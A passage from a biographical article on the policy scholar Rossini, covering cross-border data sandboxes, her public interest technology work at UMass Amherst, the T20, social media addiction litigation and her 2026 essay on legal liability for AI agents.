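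The Initiative wanted to extend this to data that crosses borders, in areas such as health, trade, transport and science. It described the approach as "adapt-and-learn", in contrast to writing a rule and forgetting it or waiting until harm has happened. Cross-border tests are much harder to arrange because a regulator can relax only its own rules. A test in hospitals in three countries would need three authorities to agree on the conditions, who may stop the test, and where a patient can complain. An informal promise by one authority would not protect against a lawsuit in another country.

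Critics object to sandboxes even within one country. Participating companies receive free advice from the regulator and can tell investors about it, which puts competitors at a disadvantage. Officials who spend months helping a product succeed may also find it harder to reject. Defenders reply that a regulator can choose participants by published criteria and publish what it learns, so that other companies benefit too. This works only if the published account is detailed, and participants usually want to keep the details confidential.

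The people whose data or money a company uses in the test carry some of the risk, and they may not know that the normal rules are relaxed. A well-run sandbox deals with this by getting their consent, limiting how many people take part and requiring compensation for harm. Smaller tests are less informative, though, because a test with a few hundred customers may never show a fault that affects one person in ten thousand. Companies that volunteer for supervision are also probably more careful than those that don't, so their results may not apply to other companies.

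Sandboxes also take up skilled officials' time, and a regulator with a small staff might do more good by publishing clear guidance for everyone. The Initiative called the method "successful" in national cases, including finance. That description is reasonable if success means that companies completed their tests and obtained licences, but those results do not show that customers benefited or that the same companies would have failed without help.

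Others were developing the idea at the same time. The European Commission's research service published a guide for cities, JRC's *Sandboxing* (2022), on using sandboxes to strengthen local data exchange. The Initiative has since turned to AI. Datasphere Initiative's *Bridging governance and growth* (2026) announced a report on AI sandboxes and the private sector, which Porciuncula presented in Lisbon in July 2026 during a five-day summer school on designing sandboxes. By then, Rossini had moved to her advisory post.

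### Public interest technology at UMass Amherst

Rossini was working at UMass Amherst by February 2025. She is a professor of practice, a title for people who teach from professional experience, and director of programs at the university's Public Interest Technology Initiative. The initiative's *Leadership Team* page lists the computer scientist Francine Berman as director and Ethan Zuckerman, a scholar of the internet and civic life, as research director.

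Public interest technology (PIT) is the study and practice of designing, using and governing technology for the good of society. A student identity card, for example, opens doors and pays for meals, but each use can also record where a student was and when. An engineer can make the card reliable and secure without asking whether the university should keep those records. Students of PIT are supposed to ask that too, and to know enough law and computing to propose an answer. The term's weakness is that people disagree about what the public interest is. A university may think that tracking attendance helps struggling students, while the students consider it surveillance.

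Rossini is leading development of a graduate course on public interest technology (PIT), according to UMass, and teaches regularly in the university's two master's programmes in public policy. She also lectures at Boston University's law school and supports student technology projects there. In February 2025, UMass Amherst (2025) announced that she would serve as interim executive director of Public Interest Technology – New England until August. Colleges, universities and their partners formed this consortium in October 2023 to train people for PIT jobs and strengthen teaching in the region.

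The work includes a programme called Ignition, in which staff from non-profits in western Massachusetts, including a food bank and a housing organisation, learned to use AI and built prototypes for problems in their own work. UMass Amherst's *Ignition initiative solves problems using AI* quotes Rossini as saying that AI "can bring real value to nonprofit work when introduced thoughtfully". She told participants to keep to their organisation's mission and the needs of the community, protect privacy, and set guidelines. Most people in the field would accept this advice, but it is harder to follow when these aims conflict, for instance when a food bank could predict demand better by collecting more information about the families it serves.

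PIT@UMass has also run a workshop on "AI Safety and Literacy" for employees of Belchertown, a nearby town. The workshop followed more than six months of planning with local officials, and the University of Massachusetts Amherst described it as a pilot that other towns could copy. "Safety" here refers to responsible use of AI by public employees, though AI researchers often use the word to mean keeping very capable systems from causing serious harm. The university credited the workshop to the initiative and its leaders as a group.

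### Think 20 and Latin America

Alongside these jobs, Rossini was a council member of Think 20 (T20) for 2024, when Brazil chaired the G20, the group of large economies. The T20 brings together think tanks that send the G20 nonbinding policy proposals. The following year, under South Africa's presidency, she co-led the T20 task force on digital transformation, which focused on connectivity and digital government, including digital public infrastructure, according to UMass Amherst's *News & Events*.

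That term covers shared systems on which many public and private services depend, such as digital identity and payments. A well-known Brazilian example is Pix, an instant payment system that the country's central bank launched in 2020. The central bank required the largest banks to join, so a customer of one bank could pay a customer of another within seconds. A small company can build a service on such a system without persuading every bank to cooperate.

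Common systems also concentrate risk, because an outage or security failure can affect millions of people at once, and a person without the required identity document may lose access to several services. The order of investment also matters in countries with poor internet connections, since a digital benefit system does little for people who can't get online. The task force covered both subjects. Think tanks draft T20 proposals together, so a co-leader may not agree with every position in them.

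UMass lists Rossini as a board member of InternetLab, a Brazilian research centre on law and technology, and Derechos Digitales, a digital rights group based in Chile. She also sits on the board of Instituto EducaDigital, the organisation that took over her Brazilian project on open educational resources. As a consultant, she has advised the Organization of American States' special rapporteur on freedom of expression.

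### Liability for platforms and AI agents

In 2026 Rossini wrote again about when technology companies should pay for harm, this time harm caused by their own products. In March she wrote about a lawsuit in Los Angeles over whether social media had been built to be addictive. The plaintiff, whom the court identified as K.G.M., began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. As Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* explains, the plaintiff's lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay rather than particular posts. They did so because Section 230, a 1996 American law, protects internet companies from liability for what their users publish.

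In *How Instagram addictiveness lawsuit could reshape social media*, Rossini called the trial the first in which an American jury had to decide whether a platform's design could itself create product liability. She expected "a powerful domino effect" in the United States and abroad, whatever the verdict. According to UMass Amherst (2026), the plaintiffs alleged negligence and counted recommendation algorithms among the harmful design choices.

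The jury later found Meta and Google liable, according to RMIT's *Will a landmark US social media addiction case trigger platform redesign?*. This makes her prediction more plausible, but one jury's verdict does not bind other courts, and companies can appeal. Her claim that either outcome would have this effect is also hard to test, because a win for the companies might have encouraged legislators to act or discouraged other plaintiffs from suing.

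The theory avoids a problem Rossini raised with trade negotiators in 2012, that companies facing liability for users' posts would delete lawful ones. A company can turn off autoplay without judging millions of posts. Design is harder to separate from content in recommendation algorithms. An endless feed harms people partly through what it contains, and a company worried about lawsuits could respond by showing less of anything controversial.

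On 2 December 2026, *Just Security*, an online journal of law and national security, published Rossini's essay *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* AI agents are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Rossini (2026) argues that essential gaps remain in legal liability for the risks of these agents, especially for the companies that develop the underlying models.

The difficulty comes partly from the number of companies involved. Suppose a small accounting firm uses an agent to answer its email, and the agent sends one client's tax records to another. The client can sue the firm. The firm may blame the company that sold it the agent, and that company may blame the developer whose model the agent runs on. Their contracts often limit what each can recover from the next. The client has no contract with the developer, so a claim against the developer would have to rest on general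 rules about careless conduct or defective products.

Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove that the company was careless. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), law professor Ryan Calo said that American courts are unlikely to apply this standard to AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence in how a company tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its system. That is difficult because the industry still has few settled safety practices to compare the company's with, and much of the evidence is in the company's own files.

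Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has sued several AI providers, sees a smaller gap. He told Axios that existing consumer protection and product liability law can do much of what is needed. He has an obvious interest in that view, but Calo also thought negligence law could push companies toward better testing, as it has in computer security. Even if both are right, some gap could remain for developers, because a client might win against the accounting firm while the company best able to correct the model pays nothing.

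The case for holding developers responsible is strongest when the fault lies in the model, because only the developer can correct it for everyone. It is weaker when a business gives an agent access to files it doesn't need or switches off a safeguard. If developers had to pay in both situations, they would probably restrict what their models can do, even for careful users. Courts could divide responsibility according to who controlled the cause, but they would need reliable records of what the agent did and why.

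Liability matters for AI safety because companies that may have to pay damages have a reason to prevent harm. This legal approach is separate from technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. A court can hold a developer liable for poor testing without deciding what goal the model was pursuing.
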